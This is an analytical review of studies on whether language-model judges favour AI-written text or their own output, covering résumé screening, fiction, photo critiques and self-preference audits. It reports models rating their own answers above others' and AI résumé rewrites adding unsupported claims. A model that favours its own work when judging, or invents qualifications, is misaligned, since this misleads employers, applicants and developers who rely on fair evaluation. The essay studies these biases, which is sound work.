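Xu and colleagues describe their result as self-preference, but comparing a model's own text with human text can't distinguish self-preference from a general preference for model-written text. Each selector compared human summaries only with its own. GPT-4o might have preferred DeepSeek's summaries to the human ones as often as it preferred its own.

They also had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B choose between their own summaries and one another's. Before quality controls, both DeepSeek and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to GPT-4o's. DeepSeek chose them 64% of the time and GPT-4o about 70%, so DeepSeek's result is not good evidence of self-preference.

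The comparisons with Llama are more compatible with models preferring their own summaries. GPT-4o chose its own summaries over Llama's about 72% of the time, while Llama was almost evenly split between the two. DeepSeek chose its own over Llama's 85% of the time, and Llama chose DeepSeek's over its own 53% of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek may have favored their own summaries, or Llama may have been worse at telling the summaries apart.

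Quality controls reduced how often DeepSeek chose its own text to 58% against Llama's and 56% against GPT-4o's. Llama had no significant preference in either comparison. GPT-4o had none against Llama but still preferred DeepSeek's text to its own. When the models polished human summaries instead, GPT-4o chose its own version only 37% of the time against Llama's and 39% against DeepSeek's. There are too few human ratings to help. Llama's estimated bias toward itself over GPT-4o based on those ratings is 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47.

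GPT-4o had the largest preference for its own new summaries over human ones, at 91%, but it often preferred other models' writing to its own. Most of that preference is therefore more likely to be for AI writing in general than for its own writing in particular. Laurito and colleagues found the same pattern with products. An applicant may gain about as much from using any capable model as from using the employer's, although Xu and colleagues did not test this directly.

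Pagan and colleagues found that some newer models slightly favored their own letters. With the résumé available, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points higher on a ten-point scale than its average for all writers. The difference was 0.19 for GPT-5-mini and 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference. But the panel of judges as a whole also rated letters by the first three models above average. Subtracting the panel's average preference for each model's letters reduces the differences to about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02 points, respectively.

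### The simulated shortlist

Employers usually choose several candidates from a larger pool, so Xu and colleagues also simulated a shortlist. For each run, they drew five candidates from one occupation and entered each of them twice, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary written by the selector model. The selector saw the ten summaries in random order and chose four finalists. An unbiased selector would, on average, give two places to each kind of summary. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each served as the selector in 30 runs for each of the 24 occupations.

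Xu and colleagues report that candidates with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. Taken literally, this means that about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places went to AI versions:

$$\frac{x}{4-x} = 1.23 \Rightarrow x \approx 2.2, \qquad \frac{x}{4-x} = 1.60 \Rightarrow x \approx 2.5$$

They do not define the percentage, and elsewhere they use "more likely" for a difference between two shares. If the percentage is also such a difference, AI versions took about 2.5 to 3.2 of the places. AI versions were ahead in all 24 occupations, with the largest advantage in business occupations such as sales and accounting and the smallest in fields such as agriculture and automobile work.

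On the literal reading, the effect is much smaller than the pairwise results suggest, probably in part because the candidates in the pool differ in substance. A selector that rates one candidate highly may give two of the four places to that person's two versions, which can't happen in a real pool where everyone applies once. The order of the résumés may also have added noise. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes tests of four models as résumé screeners. All four chose the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second, and in lists of four, the strongest résumé was most likely to be chosen when it came last. In a shuffled pool, such order effects move the result toward an even split.

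Pagan and colleagues estimated how the choice of writing model affects a shortlist when every candidate uses AI and the judges see the full résumé. They ranked 50 candidates by résumé alone, then gave the top 25 letters by one model and the bottom 25 letters by another. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates used the small model Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the difference between the models. Around two more would have lost their places even if everyone had used the same model, because the two groups' scores overlap and adding letters changes the ranking. For most candidates, the choice of writing model did not change the outcome.

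### Attempts to reduce the preference

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce a model's bias toward its own summaries. In the first, they instructed the selector to focus only on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI wrote the résumés. In the second, the selector and the two smallest Llama models decided by majority vote. The table gives the bias after quality controls, with the corresponding share for the selector's own summary in brackets.

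| Selector | No change | Instruction | Three-model vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 (91%) | 61 (81%) | 30 (65%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 (89%) | 30 (65%) | 23 (62%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 (86%) | 60 (80%) | 29 (65%) |

The instruction helped a great deal with Llama but much less with the other two models, which still chose their own summaries about 80% of the time. An employer who relied on the instruction would need to test it on the model they use.

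Xu and colleagues chose both remedies to target self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own writing. Earlier research had found that models better at this also favor their own writing more, and Xu and colleagues suggest that self-recognition could explain why the larger models they tested had stronger preferences. But the success of the remedies does not show that self-recognition is the cause. The instruction mentions humans and AI in general, not the model's own text. It also directs attention to content, which could make a selector give less weight to polished prose whether or not it recognizes the author. Testing the explanation would require at least measuring whether each selector could identify its own summaries and whether it favored the ones it identified.

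The vote is even weaker evidence, because adding random voters would also reduce the bias. Suppose that the two small models choose by tossing a coin. Half the time they disagree, and the large model decides. The other half they agree and outvote it, and their joint choice is equally likely to be either summary. If the large model chooses its own summary with share *s*, the panel does so with share

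$$\tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

and the bias falls from 2*s* − 1 to *s* − ½, which is exactly half. The actual reductions were 60% to 71%, and the small models' choices between their own summaries and human ones were indeed close to random. Most of the improvement therefore needs no explanation in terms of self-recognition. A vote of this kind would also weaken the large model's ability to pick the better candidate, since two coin tosses dilute good judgment as readily as bias. Xu and colleagues measured the fall in bias but not this possible cost.

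The cover letters offer another reason to doubt that a judge must recognize its own writing to favor it. Pagan and colleagues measured 20 features of the letters, such as word count, readability and similarity to the job advertisement. Once the job, the candidate and the judge's strictness were accounted for, these features explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the identity of the writing model did. That leaves little else specific to one author that could have affected the scores, although a judge could in principle recognize its own writing by those same features.

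### Résumés rewritten to match a posting

Many applicants ask a model to tailor their whole résumé to a particular job. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, simulated what happens when competing applicants do this for the same posting. The résumés and postings were real, predated ChatGPT and covered eight occupations. Three downloadable models rewrote each résumé in ten successive steps, using four prompting strategies. The simulation then ranked applicants by an automatic score of the similarity between résumé and posting.

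A single round of rewriting displaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. A random reordering would displace three-quarters of them on average, because each would have a one-in-four chance of staying in the top five. The résumés also became more alike, which leaves a screening system less information to tell applicants apart.

A check of every rewritten sentence against the original résumé found that 37% to 74% were unsupported. Removing or replacing that content eliminated nearly all of the apparent improvement in match and the added resemblance between applicants. But more than a third of the original top five were still displaced, so an employer who verified every claim would still get a different shortlist. It is unclear whether that shortlist would be worse, because the original similarity ranking was only a rough guide to who could do the job.

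Similarity scoring works differently from the choices in the Xu experiment. A retriever converts the résumé and the posting into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares the directions of the two vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{score}(r,p) = \frac{r \cdot p}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Here *r* is the vector for the résumé and *p* is the vector for the posting. The score is highest, at 1, when they point in the same direction. The system scores each résumé by its closeness to the posting, without comparing human text with AI text or judging which is better written. A person who copied phrases from the posting by hand could also raise their score. Pappalardo's results therefore show that AI rewriting can change who gets shortlisted even when the system has no preference for AI text. In the Xu experiment, by contrast, the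 selectors saw no posting, so a closer match to one can't explain their choices.

Some matching systems could combine the two effects. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes one in which GPT-4o-mini reads the job posting and writes an imaginary résumé for it. The system adds this résumé to the posting, then compares the combined text with real applicants' résumés. The developers added this step because résumés and postings are different kinds of document, and they found that it improved matching. But it also means that applicants' résumés are compared partly with text written by a language model, which could give an additional advantage to applicants who used one.

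Models that score applications directly also favor those that closely match the job advertisement. When Pagan and colleagues tested letters without résumés, similarity to the advertisement influenced scores almost three times as much as any other feature they measured. Telling such a model to ignore who wrote an application would not stop it from favoring applicants who repeat the advertisement's language.

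## Experiments on fiction, criticism and other creative work

Tests on creative work rely heavily on human readers for a fair baseline, and those readers often disagree. Unlike a résumé, which an employer can check against the applicant's career, a short story has no factual record to check. Matching the content of two versions doesn't provide a fair baseline either, because wording is part of a story's quality.

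### Short stories

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, had experts, lay readers and models rate the same stories. Fifty-nine people and 60 language models each wrote stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience. They and three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated all 431 stories, and 96 lay readers recruited online rated 273 of them. None of the stories carried a label. The table gives average creativity scores out of five.

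| Judges | Human stories | AI stories | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | −1.25 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | +1.20 |
| Models | 2.41 | 4.26 | +1.85 |

The models overrated AI stories by 0.65 points relative to the lay readers and by 3.1 points relative to the experts, on a scale that spans four points.

The experts may not be the better standard. They also had to guess who wrote each story and were right 94% of the time, so they may have marked down stories they recognized as AI, even without labels. They also read far more stories than the lay readers, who rated about 14 each. The AI stories repeated themselves a good deal (the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times), which becomes tiresome only after reading many of them. Experts tended to give higher scores to stories that differed more from others on the same three words, while lay readers and models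 tended to give those stories lower scores and to favor stories with a larger number of different words. But human stories also differed more from one another, so the experts could have been responding to something else that human stories share.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 by five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B and a group of 115 people rated the unlabeled stories on 11 qualities. On average across these qualities, people put the AI stories ahead by 0.14 points out of five, and Llama put them ahead by 0.40. People and Llama disagreed most about novelty, where the gap was 0.15 points for people and 0.70 for Llama.

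For overall creativity, the gap was almost the same for people (0.11 points) and Llama (0.10). Llama gave every AI story the maximum of 5, but the human stories averaged 4.90, which left almost no room for a difference. Near-perfect scores for AI stories therefore partly reflect leniency. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) reports that leniency varied widely among models that judged AI poems in the Tang style, with Mistral generous and Qwen strict.

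The comparison has other weaknesses. The human and AI stories answered different prompts, and each story had only about two human ratings. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, which may have made them seem more like the AI ones.

### Literary prose

In the tests with the most distinguished human writers, models must choose between two passages. For part of a writing benchmark in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) took 280 paragraphs of *New Yorker* fiction by authors such as Alice Munro and Jhumpa Lahiri. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a version of every paragraph from a summary of its content and style. Models, including a reward model trained to predict human approval, then chose the better-written paragraph in each pair, with every pair shown in both orders.

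| Judge | Share choosing the AI version |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% |
| o1 | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% |
| o3 | 32.3% |
| Skywork 8B (reward model) | 9.7% |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are all OpenAI models, yet their shares differ by as much as 60 points on the same pairs. No readers judged these pairs, so the benchmark has no human baseline. It rests on the assumption that the author's paragraph is better, which is plausible for writers of this standing.

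A judge that rarely picks AI text may still be poor at judging quality. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, picked the author's paragraph over the AI's every time, although it measures only whether text looks machine-made. The benchmark's developers also trained reward models on AI drafts and expert edits of those drafts, and the best of these picked the author's paragraph at least 99% of the time. When both paragraphs were human, one by an award-winning author and one by a student imitating that author, the reward model with the best overall score picked the author's 67% of the time, no better than o1.

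One experiment found that models had no preference for AI text on average. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of 30 of the exercises, and 13 models and 556 people judged which version better matched the intended style. Without labels, models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time and people chose it 55.3% of the time. With labels, both groups moved toward the text marked as human. Models still had strong preferences in some exercises. In the science fiction exercise, they chose GPT-4's version in 30 of 38 trials, while people were split 15 to 15. Judging the match to a style rather than the quality of the writing may have given the models a clearer criterion than they had in the other tests.

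### Expert and lay readers

The clearest evidence on the human baseline comes from an experiment with no model judges. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Three models received the same instructions. In a second round, the experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between unlabeled human and AI passages, and no writer judged their own work.

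The published odds ratios compare the odds that the AI passage wins with the odds that the human one does. In a forced choice where the AI passage has share *s*, that ratio is the square of the selection odds:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{s/(1-s)}{(1-s)/s} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^2$$

The MFA readers' ratio of 0.13 for the writing quality of prompted AI text therefore corresponds to a share of about 27%. The formula also reproduces the shares the study reports for fine-tuned text.

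| Readers | AI share, prompted models | AI share, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 27% | 58% |
| General | 57% | 70% |

Suppose a model judge chose the AI passage 60% of the time in both rounds. On the prompted text, its rate would be 33 points above the experts' and 3 points above the general readers'. On the fine-tuned text, it would be 2 points above the experts' and 10 points below the general readers'. The same 60% could therefore count as a severe bias toward AI, almost no bias, or a bias against AI, depending on the text and on which readers are the baseline.

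A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports a similar reversal. Experts chose the human text in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, but chose the AI text in 62% of comparisons with fine-tuned models. The 131 lay judges consistently preferred the AI text.

Earlier research found the same division. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) cites studies in which average readers preferred AI poems to those of top poets, including Shakespeare, but literary experts ranked stories by the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. In another study it cites, model judges rated AI stories about equal to those of average human writers.

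The choice of baseline readers depends on the curator's purpose. If a bookshop's assistant recommends novels to the general public, the public's taste is a reasonable standard, and experts' dislike of AI prose doesn't matter. If a literary magazine screens submissions with a model, the standard should be its editors' taste. Experts can also be biased. In the prompted round, the more confidently a detector flagged a passage as AI, the less often MFA readers chose it, and clichés and other measured features of style explained only about 16% of that effect. The rest could come from weaknesses the researchers did not measure, or from a dislike of anything that sounds like a chatbot.

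However, some knowledgeable readers cannot recognize AI writing. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people familiar with English poetry and AI writing classified poems as human or AI with only 44.7% accuracy, so a group like this could hardly penalize AI poems for being AI-written.

### Critiques of photographs

Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, collected 1,227 posts from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback. For each photo, they kept the three critiques that other users had rated highest. They then asked nine models that can read images to critique the same photos in 50 to 150 words.

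Four judges compared model critiques with human ones in 600 pairs, one for each combination of 100 posts and six of the models. Each judge saw the photo, the post and the two unlabeled critiques in random order, and chose the critique more useful to the photographer. The table gives the percentage of all pairs, including ties, in which each judge preferred the model's critique.

| Writer of the critique | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
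|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 73 | 39 | 11 | 11 |
| InternVL3 8B | 81 | 38 | 12 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 95 | 78 | 73 | 52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91 | 84 | 79 | 67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 85 |
| All 600 pairs | 88.7 | 72.2 | 61.0 | 51.3 |

The judges disagreed about the two small models at the top. GPT-4o preferred their critiques about three-quarters of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 preferred the human critique about nine times in ten. Across all pairs, Claude Opus 5 agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.8% of the time but with GPT-4o only 52.4% of the time. For the two strongest writers, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, every judge chose the model's critique at least 84% of the time.

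Length explains some of this. The human critiques averaged 54 words, and the models wrote two to three times as many. When the experimenters asked the models for critiques of 30 to 60 words, the overall shares fell to 71.0% for GPT-4o, 60.5% for GPT-5.5, 53.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.5% for Claude Opus 5. At that length, Claude Opus 5 preferred the human critiques to those of Qwen3.5 and Gemma as well, though it still chose GPT-5.5's critiques 75% of the time.

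The judges disagreed about value far more than about content. When they rated on a five-point scale how similar the two critiques in a pair were in substance, any two judges were within one point of each other for 98% of pairs. Both the judges and two human annotators, who rated 150 of the pairs in the same way, found that human and model critiques mostly made different points. People usually picked out a few aspects of a photo, and fewer than half of their critiques mentioned composition, compared with at least 97% of each model's.

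But the annotators rated only similarity, and neither they nor the photographers said which critique was more useful. Without a human baseline for its main result, the study shows how much the judges disagree with one another but not which of them is right.

### Generalizing from older judges

GPT-4o chose AI text more often than any other model in the photo critiques and the *New Yorker* test, and it had the strongest preference for its own summaries in the résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues. Results based on GPT-4o therefore probably overstate how readily newer models accept weak AI writing. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest that many openly available vision models learned from GPT-4o's outputs, so GPT-4o may have favored those models' critiques because they resembled its own style. The table is consistent with that suggestion but can't confirm it.

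Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5 as the judge lowers the AI share by 62 to 72 points for the small models' critiques, but by only 11 or 12 points for those of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, so the drop doesn't establish that the preference is fading. Newer judges are more selective, but newer models also write more text that those judges will select. Results from older judges reading older AI text therefore can't predict the result when both have changed.

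In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that a model judge preferred text by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 to expert-written sections of scientific papers in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. The preference reversed when the judge used scoring guidelines tuned to match human experts. A judge's preference can thus depend on its instructions as well as on the model, although this tuning assumes that the experts are right.

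### Why "better" is hard to establish

Creative work has no answer key, unlike mathematics and programming. Agreement among human readers is the usual substitute, but it is a weak one. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the MFA experiment, kappa for the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Averaging the verdicts of readers who barely agree gives a stable number that doesn't describe any one reader's taste very well.

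How well language models perform as judges depends on the test. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models and seven reward models on pairs of texts for which human preferences were known. The language models picked the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average and the reward models 58.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025), scores by Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o correlated at 0.57 and 0.62 with a reference ranking of poems, higher correlations than non-experts achieved. However, skill at ranking does not rule out bias toward AI writing. A judge could rank human poems sensibly among themselves, and AI poems just as sensibly, and still add half a point to every AI poem.

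Originality is also hard to judge because it depends on what else has been written. A story about a magical letter may be charming once but stale when 30 other writers have submitted the same idea. A judge that sees one pair at a time can't notice the repetition, and neither can a lay reader with a handful of stories. The preference for AI stories in the cue-word experiment could therefore be fair for individual stories but a poor basis for choosing a whole collection.

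### When the preference may be accurate

Expert readers now prefer some AI writing to human writing. After fine-tuning, AI passages beat the MFA writers' passages on quality more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors, with both groups of readers combined. The trained readers alone chose the AI passages 58% of the time. A model judge that also preferred them would agree with the experts. However, the passages were short, their content came from detailed instructions, and the human writers were also imitating the famous authors. The result does not show that a model can plan a novel, or that readers would choose its work over the originals.

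The strong models' photo critiques may also deserve to win. The human critics were volunteers writing brief comments, and a photographer who wants feedback might well prefer a fuller answer that covers light, color and composition. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 readily chose the human critique when the alternative came from a small model, which counts against a blanket preference for AI text. The two models could still overvalue a thorough, polished style that only strong models write well. Asking the photographers which critiques they prefer would help to separate these explanations.

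Accurate judgment can't explain all of these results. In both short-story experiments, model judges favored AI stories by a wider margin than lay readers did, even though lay readers are the human group most favorable to AI writing. On the small models' photo critiques, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5 gave opposite verdicts on most of the same pairs, so at least one of them was often wrong about which critique would help the photographer more.

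## Audits of whether judges favor their own model's output

Ghiasvand and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o favored some models' photo critiques because those models were trained on its outputs. Researchers have done far more work on the simpler idea that a judge favors its own text. Developers use model judges to compare and train other models, so this preference would distort their results.

Early audits counted how often a judge chose its own answer over another model's, which overstates bias when the judge writes better answers. To test this, Chen and colleagues used problems with known answers and had eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of the same seven models. Judges that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on mathematics, factual questions and programming. They were also better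 at picking the correct answer when only one of the two was right.

When strong judges preferred their own answers, they were usually right. On factual questions and programming, when the largest Qwen2.5 and Llama models chose their own answer from a pair in which exactly one answer was correct, that choice was right 81% to 89% of the time. But when the Qwen model's own answer to a factual question was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 73% of the time.

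A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each including one of its own, and exactly one answer in each pair is correct. Its own answer is correct in 95 pairs. It chooses its own answer in 94 of those 95 and in four of the other five. Of its 98 votes for itself, 94 (96%) are correct, but it also voted for itself in 80% of the pairs where its own answer was wrong.

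### A control for the judge's mistakes

Chen and colleagues found that stronger judges were more likely to vote for their own wrong answers, at least on mathematics and factual questions, which they describe as overconfidence. But a judge that fails a hard problem may also be bad at assessing other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues proposed a control for such mistakes in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026).

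They start with a question on which judge *J* gave a worse answer than a reference model *R*, according to an answer key or independent judges. They show *J* the two answers in both orders and record the probability that it votes for its own. Next, they find another model *K* whose answer to the same question was also worse than *R*'s. They put *K*'s answer in place of *J*'s and record the probability that *J* votes for that one. The difference is the extra support that *J* gives its own bad answer:

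$$\Delta(x) = p_x(J \text{ over } R) - p_x(K \text{ over } R)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the judge votes for the first model's answer over the second's on question *x*. If several models qualify as *K*, Roytburg and colleagues average over them. They then average *Δ* over all questions and test whether the result is above zero.

Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answers to three problems 70%, 50% and 60% of the vote, an average of 60%. If it gives another model's wrong answers to the same problems 60%, 50% and 55%, the differences are 10, 0 and 5 points, an average of five. The judge is bad at spotting wrong answers to these problems, but only five of the 60 points depend on who wrote the answers, even though the 60% average alone looks like a serious bias.

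Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier sets of experiments, using 16 models. The table averages their published results by task. Each result covers one judge on one set of questions.

| Task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39% | 2 points | 2 of 11 |
| Factual questions | 49% | 7 points | 7 of 11 |
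| Programming | 33% | 4 points | 7 of 11 |
| General instructions | 38% | 7 points | 5 of 8 |
| Translation | 32% | 5 points | 3 of 3 |
| Truthfulness | 35% | 11 points | 3 of 3 |
| Reading comprehension | 33% | −3 points | 1 of 3 |
| News summaries | 48% | −21 points | 0 of 4 |

Most of the self-preference measured in the paper appears to come from the judges' general uncertainty, although the abstract is ambiguous. According to the abstract, 51% of examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6%" of total self-preference, which could mean that the surviving cases contain most of the bias. But the introduction attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to general uncertainty, and according to the conclusion only 10.4% exceeds the control. The detailed results support this second reading, since the excess in the 50 results outside news summaries is on average 89.6% smaller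 than the original rate. The 51% appears to refer to whole results rather than individual examples, since 28 of the 54 results in the main table (52%) remain significant.

The 89.6% is also an average of percentages. Some judges favored other models' bad answers over their own, which counts as a fall of more than 100% and raises the average. Across the same 50 results, judges gave their own worse answers 39% of the vote, about five percentage points more than they gave other models' worse answers.

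Some strong judges kept a larger preference. The excess for Qwen2.5 72B was 20 points on mathematics, based on only 20 wrong answers, and 19 points on factual questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 23 points on factual questions. A strong model's mistake may be subtler than a weaker model's, and a judge could reasonably find it more convincing. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer, and then only substitutes of similar overall ability. Both checks gave results consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

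The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges who did this voted for their own wrong answers less often. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and in Qwen models the excess often grew. However, they prompted ordinary models to reason step by step, while the largest improvements in the Chen experiment came from models trained specifically for long reasoning.

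### The product, abstract and film data

The experiments by Laurito and colleagues used the same five models as writers and selectors, so the data can also show whether a model gives its own text extra support. Żatuchin tested this with an additive model that separates an own-model premium, *γ*, from the general effects of each writer and selector. Every writer and every selector has exactly one own-model pairing, so the calculation reduces to a difference between two averages:

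$$\gamma = \text{mean share for own text} - \text{mean share for other models' text}$$

Żatuchin used a permutation test to check whether chance could produce the premium. The test leaves the 25 shares unchanged but reassigns which of the five selectors counts as each writer's "own" model, which can be done in 120 ways. If models favored their own text, the true assignment should produce a larger premium than nearly all the others. On products, 29 of the 120 assignments produced a premium at least as large as the true one, which gives a *p*-value of 0.24.

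| Data | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Premium in points (95% interval) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | 1.3 (−2.6 to 5.3) | 0.24 |
| Abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 (−4.6 to 2.7) | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | 5.4 (−1.3 to 12.1) | 0.07 |
| Combined | | | 1.9 (−0.8 to 4.6) | 0.14 |

The combined premium of 1.9 points is much smaller than the preference the models share. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. Żatuchin estimates that the combined test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five points. It could easily have missed one below about three points.

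A regression that treats all 21,828 choices as independent instead shows a highly significant premium for the films and for the combined data. Żatuchin rejects it because the shares vary about four times as much as they would if the choices were independent, so the regression greatly overstates significance. The film result is still the most suggestive of the three. The models wrote the film summaries from memory, so a model may have favored its own summary because it matched what the model remembered of the plot.

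Żatuchin declares a commercial interest in whether models share one taste or each prefer their own text.

### When a model's text repeats its beliefs

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found a larger own-model preference in an experiment that shows why memory matters. Models received a question and two passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a model. The passages supported different answers, and only one was correct. On one set of questions, GPT-4 answered all of them correctly when it saw only the retrieved passage, but only 18% when it also saw a passage it had written with a wrong answer.

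Four models served as both writers and readers, so Żatuchin could apply the same test to this experiment. Tan and colleagues measured the preference on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$\mathrm{DiffGR} = \frac{\rho_{\text{gen}} - \rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}} + \rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

The two *ρ* terms are the fractions of answers that match the generated and the retrieved passage. A DiffGR of *d* corresponds to a share of (1 + *d*)/2 for the generated passage. By this measure, readers followed the generated passage about 80% of the time when they had written it themselves and 72% of the time when another model had. The *p*-value is 0.042, the lowest possible with only 24 assignments of four models. But readers also followed passages by the other model from the same developer 78% of the time, and passages by other developers' models 70% of the time, so much of the apparent preference for their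 own output may be a preference for the same model family.

In this experiment, a model's own text also tends to repeat the model's beliefs. A model whose answer is that a river is in Peru will write a passage that places it there, and may later rely on that passage because it matches that answer. In the product experiment, by contrast, the human and AI descriptions were based on the same features, so the model's beliefs had less influence.

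Tan and colleagues tested whether models prefer generated passages because those passages match the models' prior beliefs. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, they kept only the questions on which the model's answer from memory differed from the answers in both passages. The preference for generated text remained. In the published figures for these two models, the advantage for a model's own text also stayed at about six points after this filtering. This weakens the explanation based on belief but does not rule it out, because a model that gives one answer from memory and another in its own passage may favor both answers.

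### Audits of newer judges

Results from more recent audits conflict on whether judges favor their own answers at all. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point as equal in quality. For each judge, they measured how often it chose its own answer over an equal one in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

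Of the 20 judges, eight favored themselves, nine favored other models, and three had no significant preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model by the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. These opposing preferences mostly cancel out, so the average difference from baseline is less than two points, close to the premium in the product, abstract and film data. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found mixed results. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own output, weaker Claude models had almost no preference, and Llama 3 8B favored other models' output.

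The Yang audit's figures for individual judges are less certain than its finding that judges vary. The two scoring models disagreed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the margin within which answers counted as equal. The baseline also doesn't show how other judges rate the same text. If LongCat's answers appeal to every judge for reasons the scores don't capture, LongCat will appear to favor itself. A result near zero can also be uninformative. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time and the designated answer equally rarely, so it had almost no consistent preferences to measure.

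*The Judge Is Not Impartial* avoids the problem of appealing writers by keeping the answer the same and changing the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight unlabeled answers to every question. The main measure is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

where *r* with subscripts *k* and *j* is the place that judge *k* gives model *j*'s answer, and first place counts as 1. If the seven outside judges put an answer in fifth place on average and its own model puts it second, *D* is 3.

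On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did. Moving up one place means beating one more of the seven competing answers, so 1.22 places is equivalent to 17 more wins per 100 head-to-head comparisons. The table includes this conversion for each model.

| Model | Places higher with own judge | Comparisons won, own judge | Comparisons won, outside judges |
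|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 90% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 74% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99% | 86% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 57% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 19% | 14% |

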